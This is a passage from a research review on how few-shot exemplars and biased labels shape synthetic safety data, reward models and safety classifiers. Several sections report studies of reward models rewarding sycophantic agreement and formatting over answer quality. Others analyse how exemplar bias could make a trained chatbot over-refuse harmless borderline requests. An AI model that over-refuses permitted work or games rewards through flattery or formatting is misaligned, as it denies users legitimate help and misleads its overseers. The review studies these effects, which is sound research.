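The safety figures are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so none of the scored examples clearly helped in that category. An example from an unrelated category did at least as well there as a good response from the same category, so if the examples helped at all, they probably showed the judge how to use the scale and taught it little about safety. When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each response, adding a scored bad response barely changed overall accuracy (81.7% compared with 81.5%), while the written criterion still raised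 it to 83.6%.

This experiment could easily miss the effect that Ahmad and colleagues found, because the judge saw the same scored example for all four responses to a request. An example that raised its scores by two points would raise all four and leave the winner unchanged, apart from ties at the top of the scale. That shift would not matter to a developer who keeps only the best response, but one who keeps every response that scores at least 7 would let more poor ones into the training set.

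### Retrieved exemplars and written rules

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a large labelling pipeline that chooses exemplars for each pair of responses by searching for similar pairs that people have already labelled. Several models label the pair, and the pipeline combines their answers. It also randomises which response appears as "Candidate 1". In an early round of the project, a reward model trained on labels made with retrieved exemplars scored 0.9 points higher on average than one trained on labels made without them.

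That gain shows well-matched exemplars can be useful, but the comparison didn't vary their order or label balance. Random placement balances the answers across the whole dataset but not within each prompt. If coin flips decided the answers to a prompt's eight exemplars, only 27% of prompts would have an even split, and 29% would have at least six answers the same. Any resulting bias would differ from pair to pair.

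Other systems, such as ShieldGemma, work from a written policy without few-shot examples, so the order and balance of examples cannot bias their answers, although the yes-no biases that Huang measured still could.

The closest test of a written rule against an exemplar is Lail and Markham's, and its result for safety depends on the judge. The criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.3 points but Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only 0.5. Judges score well in the safety category mainly by preferring refusals of harmful requests, and under the criterion they are meant to favour refusals and mark down responses that could cause harm. A judge that became too strict with harmless requests, such as the one about the grandmother's email account, could therefore still have scored well.

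## Evidence from synthetic datasets that were generated from examples

A biased prompt can make a labeller put the wrong label on an existing request. When a model writes the training texts, the few-shot examples can also affect which texts exist. Someone can correct wrong labels later, but doing so won't add the kinds of requests that the generator never wrote.

### Text first or label first

A developer who wants labelled texts can have the generator write a text and then label it, or can pick a label first and have the generator write a text to fit. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) calls these the input-first and output-first approaches. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 invent tasks and worked answers to use as training data. For classification tasks, writing the input first tended to produce the same label over and over. In a task about detecting grammatical errors, for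 example, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences that had none. Wang and colleagues therefore used the output-first approach for all classification tasks.

If $x$ is the text and $y$ its label, the two approaches split the same joint probability in different ways:

$$p(x,y)=\underbrace{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}_{\text{text first}}=\underbrace{p(y)\,p(x\mid y)}_{\text{label first}}$$

Whether the text or the label comes first matters only because real generators are not ideal. If the model writes the text first, the share of each label depends on what the model tends to write. The few-shot examples can influence both steps, since their subjects suggest what to write about and their labels can bias the model's verdict on the text. Choosing the label first lets the developer control the share of each label. *ProGen* (2022) describes the usual method, in which the developer draws a label at random, with equal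 chances for every class, and inserts it into the prompt. The examples then affect only what a "safe" or "unsafe" text looks like, but the text may not fit its label.

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write claims about passages of evidence and state whether each claim was true. Each prompt contained three randomly chosen examples from a human-made dataset. Without a correction, about 90% of the generated claims would have been labelled "true", compared with 33% to 60% in the human datasets.

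Majority-label bias and recency bias cannot explain a figure that high. If the generator had copied the label of the last exemplar, it would have reproduced the human shares. If it had written a true claim whenever at least two of the three exemplars were true, the share of true claims would have been between 26% and 65%. The generator probably had its own strong tendency to write true claims, perhaps because claims that the passage supports are the easiest to write. Random exemplars with roughly the right label balance did not overcome this tendency.

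Ashok and May corrected the shift by naming the label they wanted and showing only exemplars with that label. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell whether naming the label would have been enough. They also point out that their set-up was generous, because a developer may have only three fixed exemplars and may not know the right label shares. The right share is especially unclear in safety work. For instance, self-harm was so rare in the prompts Markov and colleagues sampled that a classifier trained on its natural share would get almost no examples of it.

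A dataset with the right label shares can still be skewed in other ways. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for articles in the style of the *New York Times*, specifying only the topic. Using a classifier, they estimated that 68% of the articles were set in North America and 0.69% in Africa. The prompts contained no examples, so the skew came from the model.

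### Building ToxiGen

ToxiGen is the best-documented dataset of harmful text generated from exemplars. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built it because toxicity classifiers often flag harmless sentences that mention a minority. In text collected from the internet, such mentions often occur alongside abuse. In one earlier dataset, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could score well by reacting to the mention alone. ToxiGen avoids this by choosing each sentence's label before generating it, which produces about as many harmless sentences as toxic ones for every group.

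Hartvigsen and colleagues covered 13 groups, including Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. They took harmless example sentences from news articles and blogs, and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. Suitable sentences were scarce because they wanted toxicity without slurs or swearing. They gave GPT-3 the few they had, read through many of its responses, added the best ones to the collection, and repeated the process. They ended up with 26 sets of 20 to 50 sentences, one toxic and one harmless set for each group.

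To generate each sentence, they drew five sentences at random from one set, arranged them as a list, and had GPT-3 write the next item. The final dataset has 274,186 sentences, 98.2% of which contain no profanity or slurs. Each sentence has the label of the set its examples came from, as in the experiment where Markov and colleagues let the examples determine the label.

Hartvigsen and colleagues used a method called ALICE to generate about 5% of the sentences. At each step, ALICE combines GPT-3's probability for the next word with the score of an existing toxicity classifier, to find sentences that the classifier will misjudge.

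### How well the labels held up

Hartvigsen and colleagues checked the labels in two samples, with annotators who had experience of rating toxic language. In the first, they generated sentences from 125 prompts with and without ALICE. The second was a random sample of 8,960 sentences from the dataset. The annotators agreed with the prompt's label this often:

| Exemplars in the prompt | Sample | Ordinary generation | With ALICE |
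|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 125 prompts | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Toxic | 125 prompts | 67.7% | 40.3% |
| Harmless | 8,960 sentences | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Toxic | 8,960 sentences | 57.9% | 66.9% |

Harmless examples mostly produced harmless sentences, but toxic examples often failed to produce toxic ones. In the larger sample, annotators judged that about 42% of the ordinarily generated sentences labelled "toxic" were not toxic, while 10% of those labelled "harmless" were not harmless. Some of the mismatches in both groups were sentences that annotators found ambiguous. With ALICE, toxic prompts produced toxic sentences less reliably in the first sample and more reliably in the second. Only the first sample used the same prompts for both methods, but it included just 62 toxic prompts.

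Half of the dataset is labelled toxic. Based on the larger sample, the true share for ordinary generation would be 29 to 34%. This is consistent with a separate test set of 792 sentences, of which annotators rated 30.2% as harmful. The paper's abstract gives the more flattering figure of 94.5% for the share of toxic examples that annotators labelled as hate speech. That figure appears to refer to sentences that annotators had already rated as toxic, because it cannot describe everything that GPT-3 wrote from toxic exemplars.

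Anyone who trains on the original labels is training on many harmless sentences about minorities that are marked as toxic, which is the mistake the dataset was meant to reduce. Hartvigsen and colleagues call these labels slightly noisy. To help correct them, they released a second set of labels from a classifier trained on the 8,960 human judgements.

The annotators weren't perfect either. All three agreed on 55% of the 792 test sentences. In the larger sample, they rated a message thanking a group called MGTOW as harmless, probably because they did not recognise the group as misogynistic. Some sentences counted as label errors in the table may therefore be toxic after all.

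Hartvigsen and colleagues do not explain why the toxic prompts failed so often. One plausible reason is that toxic sentences without slurs closely resemble ordinary ones, so GPT-3 could easily have copied their topic and tone but not their contempt. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern, often following the style of past choices instead of the value behind them.

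### How a loop can narrow a category

When people pick a model's best outputs as its next exemplars, the collection gradually comes to reflect both the model's habits and their own judgement of what is a good example. Suppose that 60% of the toxic exemplars express open contempt and 40% are backhanded compliments, and that the generator reproduces these shares. The people choosing keep a fraction $a$ of the contemptuous sentences and a smaller fraction $b$ of the backhanded ones, some of which they don't recognise as hateful. If each round's selection replaces the previous exemplars, the odds of contempt after $k$ rounds are

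$$\text{odds}_k=\text{odds}_0\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^k$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.6$, the share of contemptuous sentences grows from 60% to 84% in three rounds. This happens even if people make no mistakes and keep only hateful sentences. Hartvigsen and colleagues added to their collection instead of replacing it, which would slow the growth. If people preferred unusual sentences, the share would fall instead.

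The harmless category could narrow too. The published example of a harmless prompt is about Native Americans and consists mostly of respectful remarks about history, culture and policy. GPT-3 is unlikely to continue such a list with a joke that someone tells about their own family, or a complaint about a rude neighbour who happens to belong to the group, though both would also be harmless.

Both kinds of narrowing are plausible, but Hartvigsen and colleagues did not compare the exemplars or outputs from successive rounds, so neither has been measured. In the finished texts, they found that the most common way of framing a group was to question its morality. Toxic sentences about women were longer on average than harmless ones (81 characters against 64), but toxic sentences about Asian people were shorter (77 against 93). The exemplars may have caused these differences, but testing that would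 require regenerating the data from other exemplars.

Self-Instruct also feeds a model's output back into its prompts, but with more protection against drift. Wang and colleagues started with 175 tasks written by people. To generate new instructions, they showed GPT-3 eight existing ones, always six by people and two by the model, so that the model's own writing stayed in the minority. They added a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, was below 0.7 against every existing instruction.

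The loop produced 52,445 instructions, and a fair number had little overlap with the 175 seed tasks. But ROUGE-L measures wording, so a reworded version of an existing instruction can pass the filter. Wang and colleagues also ran the loop from only one set of seeds, so their results don't show how the choice of seeds affected the topics.

In a check of 200 generated tasks, 92% of the instructions made sense but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. The design probably kept errors from spreading, because Wang and colleagues put only the generated instructions back into the prompts for further instructions. To generate inputs and answers, they used a fixed set of the human-written tasks as examples, so GPT-3's wrong answers never became examples for later ones.

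### Samples and definitions in ToxiLab

A written definition might stop a generator from treating its samples as the whole category. *ToxiLab* (2024) compares three prompts for generating hateful and sexual texts with an open Mistral model. The first uses sample texts, the second adds a definition of the category, and the third keeps the definition but drops the requirement that the output be relevant to the samples. The third prompt still mentions samples, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of samples from the effect of definitions.

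Changing the prompt made little difference. Among the hateful texts, 10.7% were duplicates with samples alone, 11.7% with the definition added, and 10.9% with the looser requirement. Classifiers trained on the three sets also performed almost equally. Changing the samples had a larger effect in one category. With the samples-only prompt, duplicates among sexual texts rose from 3.2% with short samples to 13.4% with long ones, while duplicates among hateful texts rose only from 10.7% to 13.3%. These results come from single runs without error margins, but they suggest that the samples can matter more than the instructions around them.

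Harmless texts were less repetitive than hateful ones under all three prompts, with 3.6 to 4.8% duplicates. This is unsurprising, because the generator could write about anything except hate. For the same reason, the harmless texts presumably include few borderline cases, such as a news report about a racist attack. ToxiGen's harmless sentences at least concern the same groups as its toxic ones.

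Safety training also restricts what the generators produce. In *ToxiLab*'s first tests, Mistral and Vicuna, another open model, produced valid hateful texts at least 85% of the time. Two versions of Llama 2 did so at most 10% of the time, and Google's Gemma refused. If a developer uses whichever model complies, the data will reflect that model's version of hate speech, whatever examples the prompt contains.

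### Variety with and without exemplars

Generators also repeat themselves when they have no examples to copy. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) sent the same prompt to GPT-5-mini 200 times and collected five ideas each time. In the last 50 batches, the share of ideas that nearly duplicated one from the first 50 was 4% for sustainable packaging, 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 34% for exam questions.

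Exemplars usually increase variety compared with this baseline. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu et al., 2023) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate texts for ten classification tasks, with and without real exemplars. The exemplars made the texts more useful for training and more diverse, though still less diverse than real data. Synthetic data was least useful relative to real data on subjective tasks such as recognising sarcasm. Judgements about harm are also subjective, so synthetic data may have the same weakness there.

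*Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) also found that prompts without exemplars gave the least diverse data, and attributed this to the prompt being the same every time. If that is the reason, the benefit of exemplars comes largely from changing them, and a developer who repeats the same four loses most of it. Li and colleagues drew new exemplars at random before each text and told the model not to simply rewrite them. However, redrawing can't add exemplars that aren't in the collection. There are 15,504 ways to choose five sentences from 20, but every set is drawn from the same 20 sentences.

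The choice of exemplars for the collection should therefore matter too. *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) selected radiology reports for their variety and used them as exemplars. Readers could not tell the resulting texts from real reports, and the texts were closer to real reports than those generated without exemplars. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of varied exemplars from the benefit of having any.

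None of these studies swapped one set of examples for another and compared the topics or viewpoints of the generated texts. That experiment would show directly how much a developer's choice of examples shapes the data. The closest experiments varied other parts of the prompt. Yu and colleagues added randomly chosen subtopics, lengths, styles and locations to their requests for news articles. The resulting articles used a larger vocabulary than those from the plain prompt, but still a much smaller one than real articles.

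*On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of topics given to GPT-4o and the number of texts it wrote about each. The study measured diversity by having a language model sort random samples into groups. Texts from 300,000 topics were generally more diverse than texts from 100,000. Generating more texts per topic increased diversity at first, but diversity then levelled off or fell. The texts were textbook-style material for pretraining, so the exact numbers won't carry over to safety data, but the result is a reason to avoid generating a very large dataset from a small set of seeds.

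Rewriting real texts avoids stretching a few seeds across many outputs, because each seed produces only one output. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a model removed the toxic content from a collection of real texts, one at a time. The rewritten collection was slightly more diverse than the original and far more diverse than a set of synthetic conversations. This method works only where enough real texts exist, and there are too few for the rarest kinds of harm.

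For the newest hate-speech dataset, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026, *PersonaHate*) used descriptions of speakers instead of exemplars. They gave eight models a short description of a person and had them write that person's views of one of 34 groups. The texts were more diverse than those from direct requests or fixed templates, and more varied descriptions led to more varied texts. Each request specified a positive or negative view. ToxiGen uses the requested view as the label, but Zhang and colleagues had several judges label the texts afterwards.

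Choosing the descriptions still involved a judgement about what hate looks like. Zhang and colleagues derived more than half of them from posts on a 4chan message board, using only posts longer than 500 characters that an automated tool had scored above 0.7 for attacking an identity. Posts that express prejudice politely or in a single line would rarely pass that filter. The other 200,000 descriptions came from a general collection and may cover some people who write this way.

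## Theory and experiments on training with biased data

A model trained on synthetic data (the student) learns from the generated texts and labels, not from the prompt that produced them. The few-shot examples in that prompt can therefore influence the student only through patterns they leave in the data. Some of these patterns fade as the dataset grows, while the student learns others almost unchanged.

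### How a biased labeller moves a classifier's threshold

Suppose that without any bias a labeller would give a request $x$ log-odds of $\ell(x)$ for "unsafe", and that the exemplars add a constant $b$ to every request. The labeller then writes "unsafe" whenever $\ell(x)+b>0$. In terms of the unbiased probability $p(x)$, that happens when

$$p(x)>\frac{1}{1+e^{b}}$$

Raising $b$ from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.27. Every request between those two values changes from "safe" to "unsafe", including the invented one about the grandmother's email account, which was at 0.4. All other labels stay the same.

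A student that fits these labels learns the threshold of 0.27. You can't tell from the data that this threshold is a mistake, because an unbiased labeller with a stricter policy could have produced the same labels. The same threshold also determined the labels in any held-out part of the dataset, so a student could score 100% on a held-out test and still refuse a large share of the borderline requests that the developer meant to allow.

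If the developer stores soft labels, the student learns the shifted probability, which is 64% for the grandmother's account. Hard labels can make the student more confident than the labeller. The labeller marks every request of this kind as unsafe, so the labels all agree and the student's probability may end up close to 100%.

The exemplars' effect can also depend on the text being labelled. If the unsafe exemplars all involve relatives, they may add 1 to the log-odds of an "unsafe" label for requests about relatives and nothing for other requests. The student would then learn a stricter threshold for requests about relatives than for those about strangers.

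### Random and systematic errors

Careless mistakes have a much milder effect. Say a labeller flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the text. The share of requests of a given kind that carry the label "unsafe" is then

$$q=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $q$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the threshold doesn't move. If 40% of careful verdicts on a kind of request would be "unsafe", flipping 15% of the labels at random raises the share to 43%, and the student still learns "safe".

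More data reduces only the random error. With 100 similar requests, chance moves the observed share of "unsafe" labels by about 5 percentage points, which could easily raise 43% above 50%. With 10,000 requests, it moves the share by about half a point. If the bias is constant, more data makes the student model more confident in the wrong figure, 64%.

Redrawing the exemplars for every request turns part of the systematic error into random error. If $b$ varies from prompt to prompt, the chance that a request is labelled "unsafe" is the chance that $b$ exceeds $-\ell(x)$. When $b$ is spread evenly around zero, that chance crosses one half exactly where $\ell(x)$ crosses zero, so a large dataset gives the right threshold. When $b$ is spread evenly around 1, the threshold is 0.27 again. Redrawing therefore averages out errors that differ between sets of exemplars, but not errors that all the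 prompts share, such as a bias caused by the label words.

The more accurate of two annotators can also be the more biased. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates annotators whose labels are used in a scientific study with a treated and an untreated group. One annotator flips 15% of labels at random and is 85.0% accurate. Another is 93.8% accurate but misses 30% of the true positives in the untreated group and only 3% in the treated group. If both groups were truly 40% positive, the first annotator would report 43% in each. The second would report 39% in the treated group and 28% in the untreated group, a false difference of 11 points. A student trained on the second annotator's labels could learn this difference.

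Voting among several models works only if their errors are independent. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared model annotations of YouTube replies with manual ones. The models agreed with each other more than with people, which suggests that they share an error that voting would not remove. Picking the model with the best F1 score did not reduce the resulting bias.

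### What a reward model learns from biased preferences

Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on soft labels. The training loss for a pair is smallest when the Bradley–Terry probability that the first response wins equals the stored label $t$. A reward model that fits its data therefore scores two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ so that

$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)=\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Take a pair in which an unbiased labeller would prefer the better response with a probability of 0.70, or log-odds of 0.85. A push of 1 does very different things depending on what it is attached to:

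| Bias in the labeller | Stored preference | Reward gap | Hard labels for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.85 | 100% |
| 1 towards the first position, order random | 0.66 | 0.68 | 50% |
| 1 against the better response's content | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0% |

In the second row, the better response comes first half the time, with log-odds of 1.85 and a probability of 0.86. The other half of the time it comes second, with log-odds of −0.15 and a probability of 0.46. The average probability is 0.66. The reward gap shrinks but keeps its sign, and a reward model that scores one response at a time cannot learn a preference for the first position. Few-shot examples whose answers are mostly "A" would cause this kind of distortion.

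In the third row, the bias favours the same response wherever it appears. This could happen if the few-shot examples led the labeller to prefer responses that lecture, and the better response didn't lecture. The reward model then scores the worse response higher, and collecting more pairs only reinforces the error.

The contrast is sharper with hard labels, which record only the winner. The labeller would choose whichever response comes first, so its labels on this pair would be pure noise. If the bias were against the content instead, every label would be wrong.

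The general case appears in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a theoretical paper about human raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If $s$ is the rater's state, the preferences that reach the reward model are an average over states:

$$\bar p(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1\mid s)-r(y_2\mid s))}}\right]$$

Independent effects centred on a stable preference behave like noise and average out as more labels are collected, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even if the raters are independent. The paper reports no experiments and does not cover exemplars, but the algebra is the same if $s$ stands for the set of exemplars in the prompt. A developer who uses one fixed prompt has only one value of $s$, so its effect cannot average out.

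### How further training can enlarge a small bias

When developers train another model with the reward model's scores, they usually add a penalty for straying too far from where that model started. Lee and colleagues maximise

$$(1-\beta)\,r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where KL measures the distance from the starting model and $\beta$ is 0.05. The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{(1-\beta)r/\beta}$, which here is $e^{19r}$.

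Suppose a labeller's exemplars add 0.1 to the log-odds of choosing a response that contains a lecture, enough to turn an even choice into 52.5%. The reward model learns an extra reward of 0.1 for lecturing. At the optimum, the odds of a lecture grow by a factor of $e^{1.9}$, or 6.7. If 20% of the starting model's responses contained a lecture and the responses were otherwise equally good, 63% of the trained model's responses would contain one. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, so 63% is at the upper end of what to expect. Even so, a bias that nobody would notice in the labels could become obvious in the trained model.

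The position bias has no such route. Smaller reward gaps weaken the training signal, but no feature of the responses carries the bias forward.

### Less than 1% of biased pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how much biased data it takes to change a reward model's preferences. They began with about 71,600 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 and deleted the ones containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting, always with the formatted one preferred. They trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs for each format. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

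| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The smallest amount of biased data is about 100 pairs. With only 200 test pairs, each figure could be off by 5 to 7 points, but the increase for lists, from 51.0% to 71.5%, is far larger.

These pairs had an unusually strong effect because formatting was the only difference between the responses, so nothing else could explain the label, and because the remaining data contained no lists that could have taught the opposite. Few-shot examples would rarely produce pairs that differ in only one way, but they could affect every pair in a dataset instead of one in 700.

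The percentages also show how consistently the reward model prefers a format, but they show little about how strongly, because a response counts as preferred if it scores higher by any margin. A reward model that gave every list a tiny bonus would prefer the list in nearly 100% of otherwise identical pairs, but the bonus would rarely change which response scored higher when the two differed in quality.

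Zhang and colleagues found strong formatting preferences even without deliberately contaminating the data. A reward model trained on the full GPT-4-labelled data preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%.

They also tested whether the bias carried over to chatbots trained with the reward models. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They had Llama 3 8B write five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, picked the best and worst by reward, and trained on those pairs. All the resulting chatbots used more bold text and lists than before, even the one trained with the reward model whose data had contained neither.

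In a second experiment, a chatbot generated new responses after each round of training, and the reward model scored them for use in the next round. This chatbot used considerably more formatting than one trained in a single pass, although both methods used the reward model equally often. Reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, also produced more formatting than the single pass. Adding a list raises a score more easily than improving the answer does, and each round gives the chatbot another chance to learn this.

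### Skewed preferences in existing datasets

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, started from skews that were already in the data. They studied four reward models trained on the same preference dataset and examined 2,500 pairs of responses from it. When only one response in a pair used a list or similar structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

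To test what the models had learned, the researchers rewrote responses to add one feature, changing as little else as possible. The preference models in the study, which also included chatbots used as judges, chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. The rise from 65.5% in the training pairs to 89.5% for structure does not necessarily show amplification, because the training pairs differed in many ways besides structure, while the rewritten pairs differed in little else. A feature that decides only some of the training pairs can therefore decide nearly all of the rewritten ones.

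To compare the reward models with people, the study had three people judge each of 100 rewritten pairs per feature. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the pairs for structure, since people liked structured answers too, but on more than half for jargon and vagueness. Across the study's five features, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

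A mild skew towards jargon in the labels coincided with a strong, unwanted preference for it in the models. This part of the study is correlational because all four models had the same training data. They may have favoured jargon for other reasons, such as tendencies inherited from the language models they were built from.

The starting model affects how much flattery a reward model favours, even when the training pipeline is the same. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline that were built on different language models. On questions that each could otherwise answer correctly, these three rewarded agreement with a user's wrong suggestion in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases.

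Fein and colleagues also found position bias in all five reward models. When they moved the correct answer among options A to D in a question, the models' performance varied by 2 to 28%. This bias probably didn't come from labellers who favoured responses in a particular position, since a reward model scores each response separately. The audit did not trace the bias to the training labels, and the underlying language models could have been sensitive to the order of the options before preference training.

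### Policies trained on better and worse labels

Lee and colleagues trained two summarising models that differed only in the labels used to train their reward models. One set of labels came from the plain prompt without exemplars. The other came from the detailed prompt with reasoning and agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%). People preferred the second model's summaries in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after a correction for length.

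That is a sizeable difference for a gap of 1.9 points in agreement, and there are reasons for caution. As Lee and colleagues point out, the experiment compared only two models. People preferred the second model to the untrained starting model in 67% of comparisons, but the figure was 71% in the main experiment, which apparently used the same labelling prompt. Results can evidently differ by a few points from one round of evaluation to the next.

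The reward model trained on the worse labels agreed with held-out human preferences on 77.9% of pairs, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the better labels. A developer who chose a labelling prompt by comparing the reward models' accuracy would have picked the prompt that led to the worse summaries.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues fits the calculation about position bias. They had the smallest PaLM 2 model label the summaries. It had by far the strongest position bias of the three labellers, and its labels agreed with people's on only 62.7% of pairs. Because the labels were averaged over both orders, the bias should only have weakened them. The summarising model trained on these labels still beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons. With the large labeller the figure was 71%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

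Lee and colleagues' experiment on harmlessness comes closest to the subject of exemplars and values. They used the best prompt they had found for each task, which for harmlessness contained two exemplars. A chatbot trained on the resulting labels gave responses that people rated harmless 88% of the time, compared with 76% for a chatbot trained on human preferences and 64% for the starting model.

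The reward model behind the 88% harmless rate matched held-out human preferences slightly less often than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%). Either better labels or labels biased towards caution could explain the harmless rate, because a chatbot that refuses more often will usually look more harmless. The rate alone can't show which explanation is right, but counting refusals of acceptable requests or training a second chatbot with different exemplars might have.

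### Training on generated text

When the generator also writes the texts, the student can learn from their content as well as their labels. The most direct recent test of this is *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, by Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026). They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for further rounds of training.

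The model wrote biographies in two ways. In the few-shot version, the prompt contained three real biographies of people in the relevant profession, newly drawn each time. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. Proskurina and colleagues either kept training the same model on its own output or restarted each round from the same earlier model.

After every round, the model picked a person's profession from two options. The gender gap is the root mean square, across professions, of the difference in accuracy between men and women. After the initial training on human text, it was 13.2 percentage points.

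| Text in further rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Few-shot, restarted | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Few-shot, same model | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Seeded, restarted | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Seeded, same model | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |

Every round of training on synthetic text produced a larger gender gap than any further round on human text. At the start, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses. After two rounds of few-shot training on its own output, the gap was 30 points.

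In the third row of the table, the gap peaked in round 2 and then fell almost to where it began, rather than growing steadily. It probably narrowed because the model had become worse at recognising everyone. By round 5 the model scored 24.6% on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing gives 25%, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%.

The exemplars were real biographies, drawn at random and changed constantly, so they were about as representative as exemplars can be. The gap still grew, which makes the generator's tendencies a likelier cause than the choice of exemplars. Those tendencies were also the likelier cause when nearly all the claims GPT-3.5-Turbo generated were true. Proskurina and colleagues didn't compare different exemplars, so we can't tell from their study how much a skewed set would have widened the gap. The model was also tiny by current standards.

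### A shortcut that did little harm

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected synthetic data to strengthen a model's bias but mostly found that it didn't. The model's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes when every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

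They fine-tuned one Llama 2 7B model to generate inference examples and used up to 73,080 of them to train another. They repeated this with six versions of the second model, each already trained on a different share of the roughly 392,000 human-made examples, from none to all. Then they tested each version on HANS, a set of examples designed to catch the shortcut.

The predicted pattern of better results on ordinary examples and worse ones on HANS appeared clearly in only one of the six. Further training on human-made examples usually gave better results on HANS than training on synthetic ones, but the difference was smaller than expected.

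Their counts of the data suggest why. When the second sentence followed from the first, complete word overlap was more than twice as common in synthetic examples as in human-made ones (3.9% against 1.6%). It was also about twice as common when the second sentence didn't follow. The pattern was therefore more frequent in the synthetic data but not much more misleading, since the shortcut gave the right answer for 92% of the overlapping synthetic examples and 90% of the human-made ones.

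Zhang and Pavlick then built a deliberately biased set in which the second sentence followed from the first if and only if the words overlapped completely. Accuracy on the HANS examples where this shortcut fails dropped towards zero.

This can be reconciled with the experiment on lists, where a hundred pairs were enough because they were all biased in the same direction and nothing in the data contradicted them. The full pool of ordinary synthetic inference data still contained over 2,000 counterexamples, and the link between overlap and label barely changed. How far the synthetic data changes the relation between a feature and a label matters more than how often the feature occurs.

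Few-shot examples that make a topic slightly too common in the generated texts may be harmless if the labels are right. But examples that lead the model to label borderline requests about that topic as unsafe change the relation between requests and labels.

### Safety classifiers and the way their text was written

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, used a design close to the one needed to test the effect of few-shot examples. They changed how a model wrote the harmful half of a training set, trained a safety classifier on each version, and tested the classifiers on real text. The four targets were toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers unfaithful to a source.

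In one version, they used only a prompt to try to draw out the bad behaviour. In the others, they steered the generator by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations while it wrote. They derived that direction from 128 pairs of good and bad responses, so a small set of examples also shaped this output, though not through the prompt. In the main experiment, they trained 112 classifiers on steered text, using four ways of finding the direction and seven strengths for each target.

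The best steered version beat the prompted one on three of the four targets. Overall, only 29 of the 112 steered versions beat the prompted version for their target, 19 of them on unfaithful answers and none on toxicity. Comparing the best of 28 steered versions per target with a single prompted version favours steering, because some steered versions will do well by luck.

Text that displayed the target behaviour more strongly did not make better training data. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the more successfully the generator produced the behaviour, the worse the classifier trained on its text tended to be (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57). Stronger steering generally made the texts more alike and less coherent. Blatant, repetitive flattery is probably poor training data for detecting the subtler flattery found in real responses. Choosing only the clearest cases as few-shot examples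 could cause the same problem, though this experiment didn't test that.

Deshpande and colleagues measured the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks texts, so it would not change if labels made with biased exemplars added 1 to the log-odds of every text. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would wrongly flag every text that should have scored between 0.27 and 0.5. A test of whether exemplars distort safety classifiers would also have to count false alarms and misses at a fixed threshold.

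### The link that nobody has tested directly

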